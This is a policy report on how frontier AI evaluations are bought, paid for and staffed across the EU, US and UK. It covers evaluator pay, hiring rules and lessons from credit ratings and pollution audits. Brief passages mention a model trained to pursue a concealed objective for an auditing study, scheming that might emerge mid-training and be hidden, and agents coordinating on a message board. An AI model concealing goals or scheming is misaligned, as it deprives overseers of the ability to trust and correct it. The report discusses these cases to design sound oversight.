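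The budget is small for this work. Over three years, the CBRN lot provides €600,000 ($690,000) a year, enough for about two full-time people at $350,000 each, and six organisations have to share it. One uplift trial at the $620,000 estimated earlier would use 30% of the whole lot. If all six lots last three years, the tender adds the equivalent of about ten people to an AI safety unit of over 40 (author's arithmetic).

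### Where the winners are based

FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. Its announcement of 2 February, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), lists SecureBio and SaferAI as the other members, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. FAR.AI is based in Berkeley, California, SecureBio in Cambridge, Massachusetts, GovAI in the UK and SaferAI in France. At least half of the six organisations are outside the EU. The announcement doesn't give each organisation's share of the money.

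SecureBio (2026) says its share of the work is to adapt tests it already has (including its Virology Capabilities Test), write new ones where coverage is poor, and measure how well human experts do. It calls this its second major government contract for such evaluations, after one from CAISI. The Commission gets an experienced supplier and probably pays less than it would for an entirely new set of tests. But if SecureBio has overlooked a type of threat, the Commission and CAISI may both overlook it.

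The team for sociotechnical risks is much more European. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, is working with TNO and Algorithm Audit from the Netherlands, WIK-Consult from Germany, the consultancy Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028.

These two awards partly support SamuelK's complaint that AI tenders go to "the same standard consultants" because they know the paperwork. Technopolis fits that description, at least in part, but FAR.AI and SecureBio are specialists. The awards probably differ because Europe has many people who study bias and fundamental rights but few organisations that have tested whether frontier models can help with biological weapons.

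It is less clear how open the tender was to foreign organisations. SamuelK told a reader that eligibility depends on the bidder's country and that subcontractors only have to pass sanctions and exclusion checks, but part of this advice came from an AI-generated summary of the tender. FAR.AI, an American organisation, leads its consortium rather than working as a subcontractor, so the rules evidently allowed this in some way.

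Independence could be a harder problem than nationality. Experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model under Article 92 must be independent of AI providers. SecureBio also evaluates models for Anthropic and needs the company's approval to publish its findings. Helping to build the Commission's tests may not count as an appointment under Article 92, but SecureBio's independence will come into question if the AI Office asks it to test one of Anthropic's models.

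### American and British purchases

CAISI's best-documented purchase is for similar work on chemical and biological risks. In August 2025 it signed ordering agreements with five suppliers, all with American addresses, according to GovernmentContracts.us' *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). The suppliers are SecureBio, Frontier Design Group, Signature Science, the research institute Battelle and the consultancy Deloitte. An ordering agreement sets the terms on which an agency can place orders, but doesn't oblige it to place any. The agreements ran for a year and allowed four one-year extensions.

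Signature Science (2025) says CAISI will issue orders under a $3 million ceiling. If the five contractors share that ceiling and CAISI uses every extension, the ceiling averages $600,000 a year, slightly less than the EU's CBRN lot. If each contractor has its own ceiling, the maximum is $15 million (author's arithmetic). Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, an entry in a contract database, lists $331,800 in orders placed with SecureBio, or 11% of $3 million. That would pay for about one person for a year, so the ceiling is a poor guide to what CAISI buys.

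CAISI (now spelled CAISSI on NIST's website) has also asked which companies could host and run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for its evaluations. The notice, described in MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, was market research and did not offer a contract. Some American spending will also come from other budgets, because NIST expects the centre to develop and run evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

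UK AISI buys more and publishes more about its purchases. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signs its contracts.

| What the contract covers | Supplier | Value | Bids and award criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities | Rethink Priorities UK | £5 million ($6.7 million) | 18 bids; quality 70%, price 20%, social value 10% |
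| Participants for studies of how AI affects people | Prolific Research USA | £5 million ($6.7 million) | 2 bids; price |
| Running a fund to obtain outside evaluations | Smarter Society | £2.3 million ($3.1 million) | – |
| Methods for monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure | – | £348,959 ($464,000) | – |
| Outside review of UK AISI's own risk assessment methods | – | About £64,000 ($85,000) | Technical quality and price |

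The first three alone come to £12.3 million ($16.4 million), over five times CAISI's $3 million (author's arithmetic), though the contracts cover different periods.

The first contract is for outside research and evaluations in two of the fields the institute tests itself. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a final value of twice that, without explaining the increase. DSIT used a government list of pre-approved suppliers, so it didn't have to advertise the contract publicly, but it still received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. This suggests that plenty of organisations, at least in Britain, will bid for such work, though it is weak evidence of how many could do it well.

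DSIT (2025) hired Prolific to supply participants for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people. Prolific is a British company that recruits people for online research, and it won the work through its American arm. An average uplift study would have 200 participants for four hours each, which is far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's. Most of the other studies would have about 1,000 participants for between 10 and 90 minutes. In total, participants would spend roughly 19,000 to 76,000 hours on the studies, at £66 to £259 an hour if the institute spends the full £5 million (author's arithmetic). Ordinary volunteers cost far less, so the budget probably allows for specialists or for the largest studies, which could have 25,000 participants.

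The British government has also paid for help with buying evaluations. In October 2024, DSIT (2025) hired Smarter Society for five months to administer a fund that would "massively increase" the number of evaluations in the institute's suite. DSIT had allowed for up to £5.3 million and awarded £2.3 million. The award came 12 days after the closing date, whereas the winners of the EU tender started over four months after their deadline (author's arithmetic). Ordering from a pre-approved list is much faster than an open tender, but organisations that aren't on the list can miss the chance to bid.

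The six-month infrastructure contract (DSIT, 2026) and the review of methods listed on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, are closer in size to a single research project. DSIT has also ordered chemical and biological tests, in *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* and *AISI ChemBio* (2025), so all three governments have paid for tests of these dangers. *Centre for AI Measurement* (Find a Tender, 2026) records the largest British award of this kind, £10.5 million ($14 million) to NPL Management, which runs the national measurement laboratory. That award is for AI assurance in general and may do little for frontier testing.

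Grants are available in more countries than contracts are. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project for universities and non-profits in Britain and other countries. The steps it lists, from application to kick-off meeting, take about 10 to 12 weeks (author's arithmetic). The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, which is awkward for a small group with no reserves. A grant also gives the institute less control than a contract does, because the researchers propose the project.

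### Five ways to pay

In all these purchases, taxpayers pay and a public body chooses. Evaluations and audits that governments don't buy need another source of money.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary client | The developer | The developer | Audits under the Illinois law | Lenient evaluators may get more work |
| Assigned evaluator | The developer | A regulator, or chance | California's November proposal, if the state assigns auditors | The evaluator may lack the right skills |
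| Pooled fund | Several developers, often with other donors | The fund's managers | The AI Safety Fund | Developers can stop contributing |
| Public levy | Developers, through compulsory fees | A public body | Nuclear inspection in the US | Politicians can cut the fees or the inspections |
| Philanthropy | Donors | The evaluator, if a developer agrees | METR | Donors may leave, and developers may refuse access |

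The ordinary client arrangement needs the least new law, which helps explain why Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use it. It also gives evaluators the most to lose by being strict. An evaluator with five clients that each pay the same amount loses 20% of its revenue if one leaves, and few other frontier developers could replace that client.

A pooled fund weakens the tie between one developer and one evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund started in 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. A larger and more recent pool, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, combines money and computing from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI with contributions from Amazon Web Services, the British, Canadian and Australian governments, and private donors. Its first round gave over £27 million ($36 million) to over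 60 projects, an average of around £450,000 each (author's arithmetic).

That money went to research on making AI systems behave as intended, which companies could easily support because it didn't cause anyone's product to fail a test. They seem less likely to pay every year into a fund for hostile audits of their own models. The institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so an auditor couldn't rely on this money to fund a permanent team.

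A levy would solve that problem by making payment compulsory. IFP's $84 million centre would cost 0.056% of the $150 billion in combined revenue assumed earlier, or $10.5 million for each of eight developers (author's arithmetic). The sum is small enough that the obstacle is political. Congress would have to pass the levy and then not interfere when the public body published embarrassing findings.

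### METR's and AVERI's rules

METR takes no evaluation fees from developers and no donations from their employees, but it accepts free model access and tokens. In the hypothetical 30-task evaluation, running the model accounted for $32,000 of the $207,000 cost of testing each additional model, so free tokens would save an evaluator about 15% of that cost (author's arithmetic). METR could cover that amount with donations if it had to.

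Whoever pays its salaries, an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, and if it offends the developer it may get nothing to test next time. Refusing the developer's money removes one reason to be lenient, but only a legal right of access would remove this one. METR's freedom to publish findings from its work at Anthropic without approval helps, because a company that ended the arrangement after a bad report would look guilty.

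When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which was to pay for 14 staff over two years. Its donors included current and former employees of frontier AI companies, but no executives. Miles Brundage, AVERI's founder, welcomed these donors as people who know what goes wrong inside the companies and want more accountability. METR's rule would exclude donations from the current employees.

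Both positions are defensible because the two organisations do different work. AVERI promotes audits and helps to design standards for them, so it has no verdicts on particular models to sell and much less need for free model access. Its donors could still influence which standards it recommends. They include Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed private assessors, and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance and standards for AI systems and could gain if audits became common.

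### What happened to credit ratings

Credit rating agencies are the usual cautionary example of letting companies pay for their own evaluations. They grade bonds by the risk that the borrower will not repay. Until about 1970 they sold these ratings to investors, and then they began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

Of the two largest agencies, Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed for corporate bonds in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared ratings that both agencies gave to the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than those of Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The timing suggests that the source of the fee affected the ratings, though something else might have changed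 in 1974, and the study can't show which ratings were more accurate.

The consequences were much worse in the 2000s, when agencies rated bonds built from thousands of home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for the US government, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that grade in 2006. A few large banks arranged many of these deals and could take their business to another agency.

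Fees were only one cause of the credit rating agencies' mistakes. The agencies also relied on models that assumed house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country at once, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. AI evaluators face both problems, because they have few possible clients and their tests may not bring out what a model can do.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind. Issuers would still have paid for the ratings but would no longer have chosen the agency. The final law replaced the board with a study, and issuers still choose their agencies.

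### The Gujarat trial

The Indian state of Gujarat has tested a similar idea. Its highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

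The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of being paid by the factory.
- Other technicians returned to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, a pattern that honest measurement would be very unlikely to produce.

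Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained merely by the new system attracting more honest people. The factories reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. They presumably expected the regulator to act on bad reports now that it could trust them.

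The trial tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. A government that assigned auditors at random but never checked their work might get little of the benefit. The trial also doesn't show that a levy works better than a direct fee when the client can't choose the auditor or withhold payment.

Another difference between AI evaluation and pollution audits makes the fourth change difficult. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit, but two competent evaluators might get different scores from the same model because one prompted it more skilfully. Paying evaluators for agreement could therefore lead them to use the same mediocre methods. Paying a fixed fee and investigating large differences in scores would be safer.

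Repeat checks would be cheap. If eight developers each had five evaluations a year and a public body repeated one in five, it would repeat eight a year. This would cost about $1.7 million if the tests already existed (author's arithmetic). The body would need the same access as the original evaluator and the same version of the model.

Random assignment is harder in a small market. If a developer has a continuous team of 15 assessors, and a new team needs two months to learn the company's systems, each change of team would cost $875,000 in staff time at $350,000 per person per year (author's assumptions and arithmetic). Three-year assignments would make this cost less frequent, but would also give the assessors and the developer more time to become friendly.

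An independently chosen auditor also needs the power to look around. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. A randomly assigned inspector who had to announce every visit might have missed it too. OpenAI's control over which employees Apollo may interview raises a similar concern.

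### The case for licensed private assessors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar whom California consulted, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation in 2019 and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their scheme, a government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum level of some risk. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome, and requires AI companies to hire one. The regulators compete for clients by finding cheaper and less intrusive methods. The government checks their results and takes away the licence of any that fall short.

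Hadfield and Clark favor private regulators mainly for their speed and skill. Legislatures write detailed rules slowly, and agencies struggle to hire people who understand the newest systems. A private regulator could pay more, change its tests in a week, and serve companies in several countries if each country licensed it. Governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision Hadfield and Clark think should be a public one.

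Fathom has turned this into a legislative campaign and backed California's SB 813. Its version was voluntary, and an early draft of the bill encouraged developers to take part by offering those with an IVO's certificate a defence against some injury lawsuits. The law that passed gives an audit much less weight in court, which is better for injured people but gives developers less reason to pay for an IVO.

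Clark's company would be a client in such a market, so he has an interest in its design. His argument could still be right, because the hiring problem is real and a public agency that can't recruit wouldn't be much use, even if it were independent.

### The case against, and the replies

Critics worry most that assessors would compete on leniency as well as price and speed, since developers would like all three and customers can't easily tell a lenient assessor from an efficient one. Hadfield and Clark reply that an assessor that passed unsafe models would lose its licence. That threat works where failures are common enough to measure. Catastrophes from AI should be rare even if assessors are careless, so a bad assessor could have a clean record for years.

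The form of payment could make this worse. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han used a mathematical model of companies and private regulators that copy the most successful strategies. In the model, paying regulators a bounty only when they caught unsafe behaviour worked badly, because companies adjusted to how closely they were being checked, and regulators then earned too little to justify better methods. The researchers recommend paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss something they should have found. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and the approach requires a government that can tell what a regulator should have found.

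This leads to Khan's objection that five frontier developers are too few to justify a private market. A government able to judge the assessors needs many of the people who could do the assessments. The PCAOB's budget adds roughly 2% to what companies pay their auditors, and supporters of a private market can cite this as evidence that supervision needs far fewer people than auditing. But the PCAOB checks work done to settled accounting standards. Frontier evaluation has no equivalent yet, so for now its supervisors would need to be nearly as expert as the assessors.

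Assessors can be tested on models with planted faults, without waiting for a disaster. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. A licensing body could set the same kind of test, with a different fault each year, and refuse a licence to anyone who missed too many.

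Such an examination wouldn't cover everything, because people who plant a fault know what kind it is, and real faults may be stranger. A government would still learn more from it than from a résumé or a description of methods, which are much of what applicants would have to submit under California's IVO law and the FRONTIER Act. It would also help with the leniency problem, because an assessor that found planted faults in the examination but seldom reported faults at its clients would invite suspicion.

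Public assessment can also fail. An agency can be slow, its staff can be badly paid, and the politicians who oversee it can tell it to go easy on an industry they favour. The OCC's falling fees and staff numbers show how quickly a government can change its policy on supervision. Private assessors with several sources of income might keep working through such a change, provided the law still required their work.

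Whether a private firm does the evaluation and whether the developer chooses that firm are separate questions, though the dispute often treats them as one. A public body could license several assessors, assign one to each developer, pay them from a levy, and repeat some of their tests with its own staff. This would keep private-sector pay and methods while adopting most of what worked in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act provides for licences but lets each developer hire its own IVO, so Congress would mainly have to change who appoints the IVO and who pays it.

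## How do pay and hiring rules decide where evaluators work?

The best-paid evaluators at UK AISI and CAISI earn a little under $200,000 a year. METR's advertised pay for running evaluations starts at $286,000, and a frontier developer probably pays a senior researcher over $600,000 in salary and shares. Public institutes' rules on citizenship, security clearance and shareholdings also exclude many of the people they might otherwise attract. Most experienced evaluators seem to work in or near San Francisco and London, so an institute elsewhere can create posts that cost less to fund and still fail to fill them.

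### What six employers pay

In August 2026, METR offered $286,000–503,000 for a role running models on tests and checking the results (*Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*). An engineer who protects METR's own systems can earn up to $579,000 (*Platform Engineer, Application Security*).

Governments pay much less. The AI Security Institute's September 2026 job notice, *Misuse Red Team*, lists five pay levels from £65,000 to £145,000. NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) offered $121,785 to $197,200 for a post at CAISI. The upper figure is that year's ceiling on the general federal pay scale.

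| Employer | Pay for a senior technical post | In US dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | $640,000, including shares | $640,000 | Author's estimate |
| METR | $286,000–503,000 | $286,000–503,000 | Notice, August 2026 |
| CAISI | $121,785–197,200 | $121,785–197,200 | Notice, February 2026 |
| UK AISI | £105,000–145,000 | $140,000–193,000 | Top three pay levels, September 2026 |
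| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | S$100,000–180,000 | $77,000–139,000 | Author's estimate |
| AI Office | €50,000–87,000 | $58,000–100,000 | Author's estimate for contract staff |

The developer figure is the $900,000 all-in cost used in earlier estimates, minus benefits, payroll taxes and overhead. Actual packages vary widely. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median pay of American professors in economics and similar subjects, which is $80,000–124,000. That could be as much as $370,000 (author's arithmetic).

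Benefits narrow the gaps slightly. UK AISI pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, but this excludes the "technical allowance" that makes up almost half of its top salary. At the top level the contribution is about £21,600, which brings total pay and pension to around $222,000 (author's arithmetic). AI Office staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, and their upper figure in the table includes the 16% allowance for staff who move from abroad.

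The gap between METR and UK AISI is also growing. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a 2025 notice, lists the same £145,000 maximum that UK AISI offered in 2026. The institute has since raised the base salary by £5,835 and cut the allowance by the same amount, so the only gain at the top is about £1,700 more in pension contributions (author's arithmetic). METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* listed a maximum of $450,000 in December 2025 and offered $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. METR's August 2026 maximum of $503,000 is 12% higher, though for a different post.

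### METR's hiring problem

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised substantial funding. According to Business Standard's report on the interview, METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. It has since secured the $71 million in commitments described earlier.

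Others also think the pool of qualified evaluators is small. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says that "the AI universe is a very small one". Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, and says that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. That figure covers all private employers, so it overstates the share who join frontier developers.

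But the shortage at $503,000 might not exist at $640,000. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", but base salaries exclude shares, which a non-profit can't offer. Paying 35 people $640,000 instead of $503,000 would cost an extra $4.8 million a year before payroll costs (author's arithmetic). METR could afford this, although the higher pay might only attract people from other evaluators.

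Developers also offer access, which Hashim suggests may tempt outside experts even more than money, because much of what matters in AI happens where outsiders can't see it. Embedded placements could therefore help METR recruit. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* advertises a job connected with its investigations inside developers, and a researcher in that job could see a developer's internal systems without becoming its employee.

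### Who can apply

| Employer | Nationality | Security checks | Length of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Any, with likely visa sponsorship | – | – |
| UK AISI, technical posts | Almost any, with visa sponsorship | Basic check for all; clearance for some | – |
| CAISI | US citizens, in one listing | Top-secret clearance for one cyber post | Extendable for up to four years |
| AI Office | EU citizens | Character references | One year, extendable to six in total |

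Under these rules, where researchers can work depends partly on their citizenship. A British researcher without a second citizenship can't join the AI Office and probably can't join CAISI. An American can join METR or UK AISI but not the AI Office. A French researcher could join the AI Office or UK AISI, or METR with a visa.

Most American employers that want to hire a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa must enter a yearly lottery for a limited number of visas. METR (2026) says it can probably sponsor a "cap-exempt" visa, which is outside that limit and doesn't require the lottery. The job-board copy of *AI Standards Architect*, a NIST posting for a job at CAISI, is labeled "U.S. Citizen Only" and "No H1B".

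Security clearance further restricts who can do the most sensitive work. In one notice, CAISI requires cyber specialists to have a current TS/SCI clearance, which covers top-secret intelligence, when they apply. Most people with this clearance work for government agencies or their contractors, so METR staff with no government background would generally be ineligible, however skilled. In Britain, a newcomer can start some technical jobs without clearance, but the AI Security Institute's *Careers* says that the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent UK residency and the highest usually requires ten. A specialist who moved from San Francisco to London in 2026 might therefore be unable to do the most secret work until 2036.

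The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract posts in 2027, for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technologists. Some of the requirements have little to do with testing models. Recruits need a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another, and must pass the EU's standard recruitment test. Applications closed on 8 September 2026, almost four months before the earliest posts could begin, and the Commission may still postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget falls short.

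Short contracts are less attractive to people who would have to give up a permanent job. CAISI may also put recruits on a one-year trial, after which they lose their jobs unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Someone leaving a $640,000 job would take a pay cut of at least two-thirds for a post that might end within a year.

### Shares and former employers

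Former employees of AI developers often have the most useful experience and the worst conflicts of interest. Suppose a researcher leaves OpenAI for CAISI with $2 million of the company's shares. If the shares rose 10%, the researcher would gain more than a year's pay at CAISI's top salary (author's arithmetic). CAISI requires new staff to disclose their financial interests within 30 days of starting and every year after that. American law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own investments, so this researcher would have to sell the shares or stay away from OpenAI's models. Selling can be difficult while a company is private, because staff often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale.

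Federal ethics rules also generally keep new employees off matters that involve an employer they left within the past year, unless the agency authorises it. California's audit law has a similar 12-month restriction. Such a rule has little effect on a public institute that tests five developers' models, because a recruit from one developer can work on the other four, but it would exclude a company's recent staff altogether from a team embedded in that company.

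METR handles conflicts more flexibly, by reducing them where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. A strict ban on former developer staff would deprive any evaluator of experienced people. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. Requiring people to sell their shares and wait a year before assessing a former employer keeps their experience available and removes the most obvious temptations, though an evaluator could still hope for a job at the company later.

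### Ways round the pay cap

UK AISI's technical allowance is the clearest example of special pay authority. At the top level it adds £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605, nearly doubling what the institute could otherwise pay. American rules have made hiring quicker but haven't raised the maximum salary. CAISI recruits under direct-hire authority, which the government allows when there is a severe shortage of candidates and which lets managers skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans.

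ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reports that CAISI uses guest researchers and works with non-profits, as well as hiring directly. NIST can also engage researchers through universities, but its *Assistant Research Scientist (PREP0003709)* lists a salary of only $60,000–120,000 for such a post. That pay might attract academics, but it wouldn't attract anyone who had turned down CAISI because of the salary.

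Secondments, in which people work temporarily for another organisation, can avoid the pay cap if the original employer keeps paying the salary. UK AISI uses them. They work well for staff from universities or security agencies, but a developer's employee on secondment would be assessing the industry that still paid them.

Using contractors is the most direct way around the pay cap. An evaluator at METR's top salary costs about $729,000 a year with overhead, roughly twice as much as one at CAISI's top salary, but three months of the METR evaluator's time costs about $182,000 (author's arithmetic). METR already gives the AI Office technical assistance and works with UK AISI, so governments can use people they could not hire on their own pay scales. But contractors take their experience with them when they leave.

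### How concentrated is the workforce?

Nobody has published a census of evaluators, so the best available evidence is the headcounts that some organisations disclose. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, mostly in London. METR, Transluce and Vals AI, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, together have about 67 to 86 people, based on the latest numbers for each. The AI Office's safety unit in Brussels has just over 40. London and the Bay Area have about four-fifths of the staff counted here (author's arithmetic).

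That share is probably too high. The count omits CAISI, SecureBio in Massachusetts and the Asian institutes, and some of UK AISI's staff work in other British cities. Adding 40 people for CAISI, a guess, lowers the share to about 70%. But the count also omits Apollo Research in London and FAR.AI and Redwood Research in Berkeley, and including them would raise the share. The size of the whole field is also uncertain. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a film's claim that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety, which is hard to believe when UK AISI alone has over 100 technical staff.

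Employers also favour these two places in their job notices. METR expects technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, and NIST advertised its agent security post in San Francisco, though its headquarters are in Maryland. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so an evaluator in either place can recruit their former staff without asking them to move.

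### What would 100 evaluators cost?

The table shows the cost of a team of 100 at the top pay each employer offers, plus 25% for benefits and payroll taxes and $100,000 per person for management, support, premises and equipment. For CAISI, this comes to about $350,000 per person, in line with earlier estimates.

| Pay scale | Cost per person | Cost of 100 people a year (author's arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
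| Frontier developer | $900,000 | $90 million |
| METR, Berkeley | $729,000 | $73 million |
| CAISI, United States | $347,000 | $35 million |
| UK AISI, London | $341,000 | $34 million |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | $273,000 | $27 million |
| AI Office, Brussels | $225,000 | $23 million |

A 100-person team in Brussels would cost less than a third as much as one in Berkeley, but a shortage of specialists could make its work more expensive than a London team's. Suppose 30 of the 100 have to be specialists who have already tested frontier models, and the amount of work the team can finish is proportional to how many of them it has. If the Brussels team fills only ten of those posts, it pays 80 people $18 million and finishes a third of the work. At that rate, the work of a full team would cost $54 million, compared with $34 million for a fully staffed team in London.

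Under these assumptions, a Brussels team has to fill at least 18 of its 30 specialist posts to work more cheaply than a full London team. A London team needs to fill only 12 to work more cheaply than a full Berkeley team (author's arithmetic). A public institute that pays less than METR can therefore be good value even with many vacancies, but low salaries stop saving money if they leave too many posts unfilled.

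Splitting the team between two cities would avoid some of the problem. Employing 30 specialists in Berkeley at METR's pay rates and 70 colleagues in Brussels at the AI Office's rates would cost about $38 million, around half as much as employing everyone in Berkeley (author's arithmetic). The two groups would have to work across a nine-hour time difference, and security rules might prevent them from sharing some material.

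### Can accountants and security testers retrain?

The answer depends on which part of an audit the evaluators would do. Checking whether a company followed its own rules is close to what accounting firms already do, and training for it exists. ISACA, a professional body for people who audit computer systems, offers certificates in AI audit, AI risk and AI security management, and plans to add one in AI governance in early 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*. A certificate may show that someone can examine an organisation's controls, but it is much weaker evidence that they can find an ability that a model doesn't show in ordinary tests.

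Legal 500's *Finding AI Governance Talent* (2026) describes a search for consultants to check a technology company's uses of AI against its internal policies. The recruiters found only a handful of people doing this work, at a Big Four accounting firm and some IT companies. They mostly put forward lawyers with experience in privacy or risk management, and the client trained its consultants thoroughly before they handled real cases. Later searches went much faster. This is encouraging for compliance audits, but these consultants had an established framework to apply, and frontier evaluation mostly lacks one.

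Security testers can move into technical work more easily. The minimum requirements in CAISI's cyber job notice include a suitable degree and at least a year of advanced work on attacking computer systems, but not experience with AI. Someone who knows how to break into a network can judge whether a model is doing it well, and can learn on the job how to run the model.

By the author's rough estimate, an experienced auditor might need three to six months to learn to check a developer's compliance, a security tester might need six to twelve months to contribute fully to cyber evaluations, and someone who designs new tests and interprets the results might need two to four years. There is no settled textbook for that last job. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest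 AI effectively, and that results vary more as tests move from single models to groups of agents.

A large firm can also buy expertise instead of training people. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads Accenture's work as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Many big consultancies sell AI services, so a strict rule against such ties could exclude some of the firms best able to hire and train hundreds of people.

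The number of teachers also limits training. If the field has 300 experienced evaluators, a fifth of them each train two newcomers at a time, and training takes two years, the workforce would take about four years to double (author's arithmetic). Illinois's audit duty begins in 13 months, which is enough time to retrain auditors for a narrow compliance check but not to train many people to design tests.

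A bill before the Massachusetts legislature would greatly increase demand for the second group. Irwin reports that it would require yearly compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. If eight developers each needed a permanent team of 15, that would take 120 people, or 40% of those 300 (author's arithmetic). Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, told Irwin that she and her colleague Don Beyer are drafting a federal bill under which the government would do some of the work itself until there are enough private assessors. The government would still have to recruit from the same few hundred people, and it can currently offer them less than $200,000.

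## Which jurisdictions can host this capacity?

California and the United Kingdom have most of the experienced evaluators and offices of the leading developers, but neither has a legal right to test an unreleased model. The EU has legal powers, but its cybersecurity agency waited five months for a version of Claude Mythos after UK AISI tested the first version. No jurisdiction meets every condition for hosting frontier evaluation, so most governments will have to rely on another country for at least part of it.

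### What a host needs

A host needs access to unreleased models, the legal power to demand that access, specialists, money, secure facilities and credibility abroad. Money can buy secure facilities within a year or two and attract specialists more slowly, but a developer or its government can still refuse access. Other countries are more likely to believe the results if the host publishes them and doesn't let companies or politicians change them.

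How close evaluators have to be to the developer depends on the kind of work they do. Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders assess a model's whole training run, because scheming might appear partway through training and be hidden by the end. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes the three levels of access that Apollo wants. Evaluators could test intermediate versions of the model remotely. Examining the training data from a distance is harder, and reviewing how the developer's staff reacted to each warning sign would require internal documents and people willing to explain them.

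Evaluators can have limited access even when they work on a developer's premises. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, but the agreed scope of their work excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

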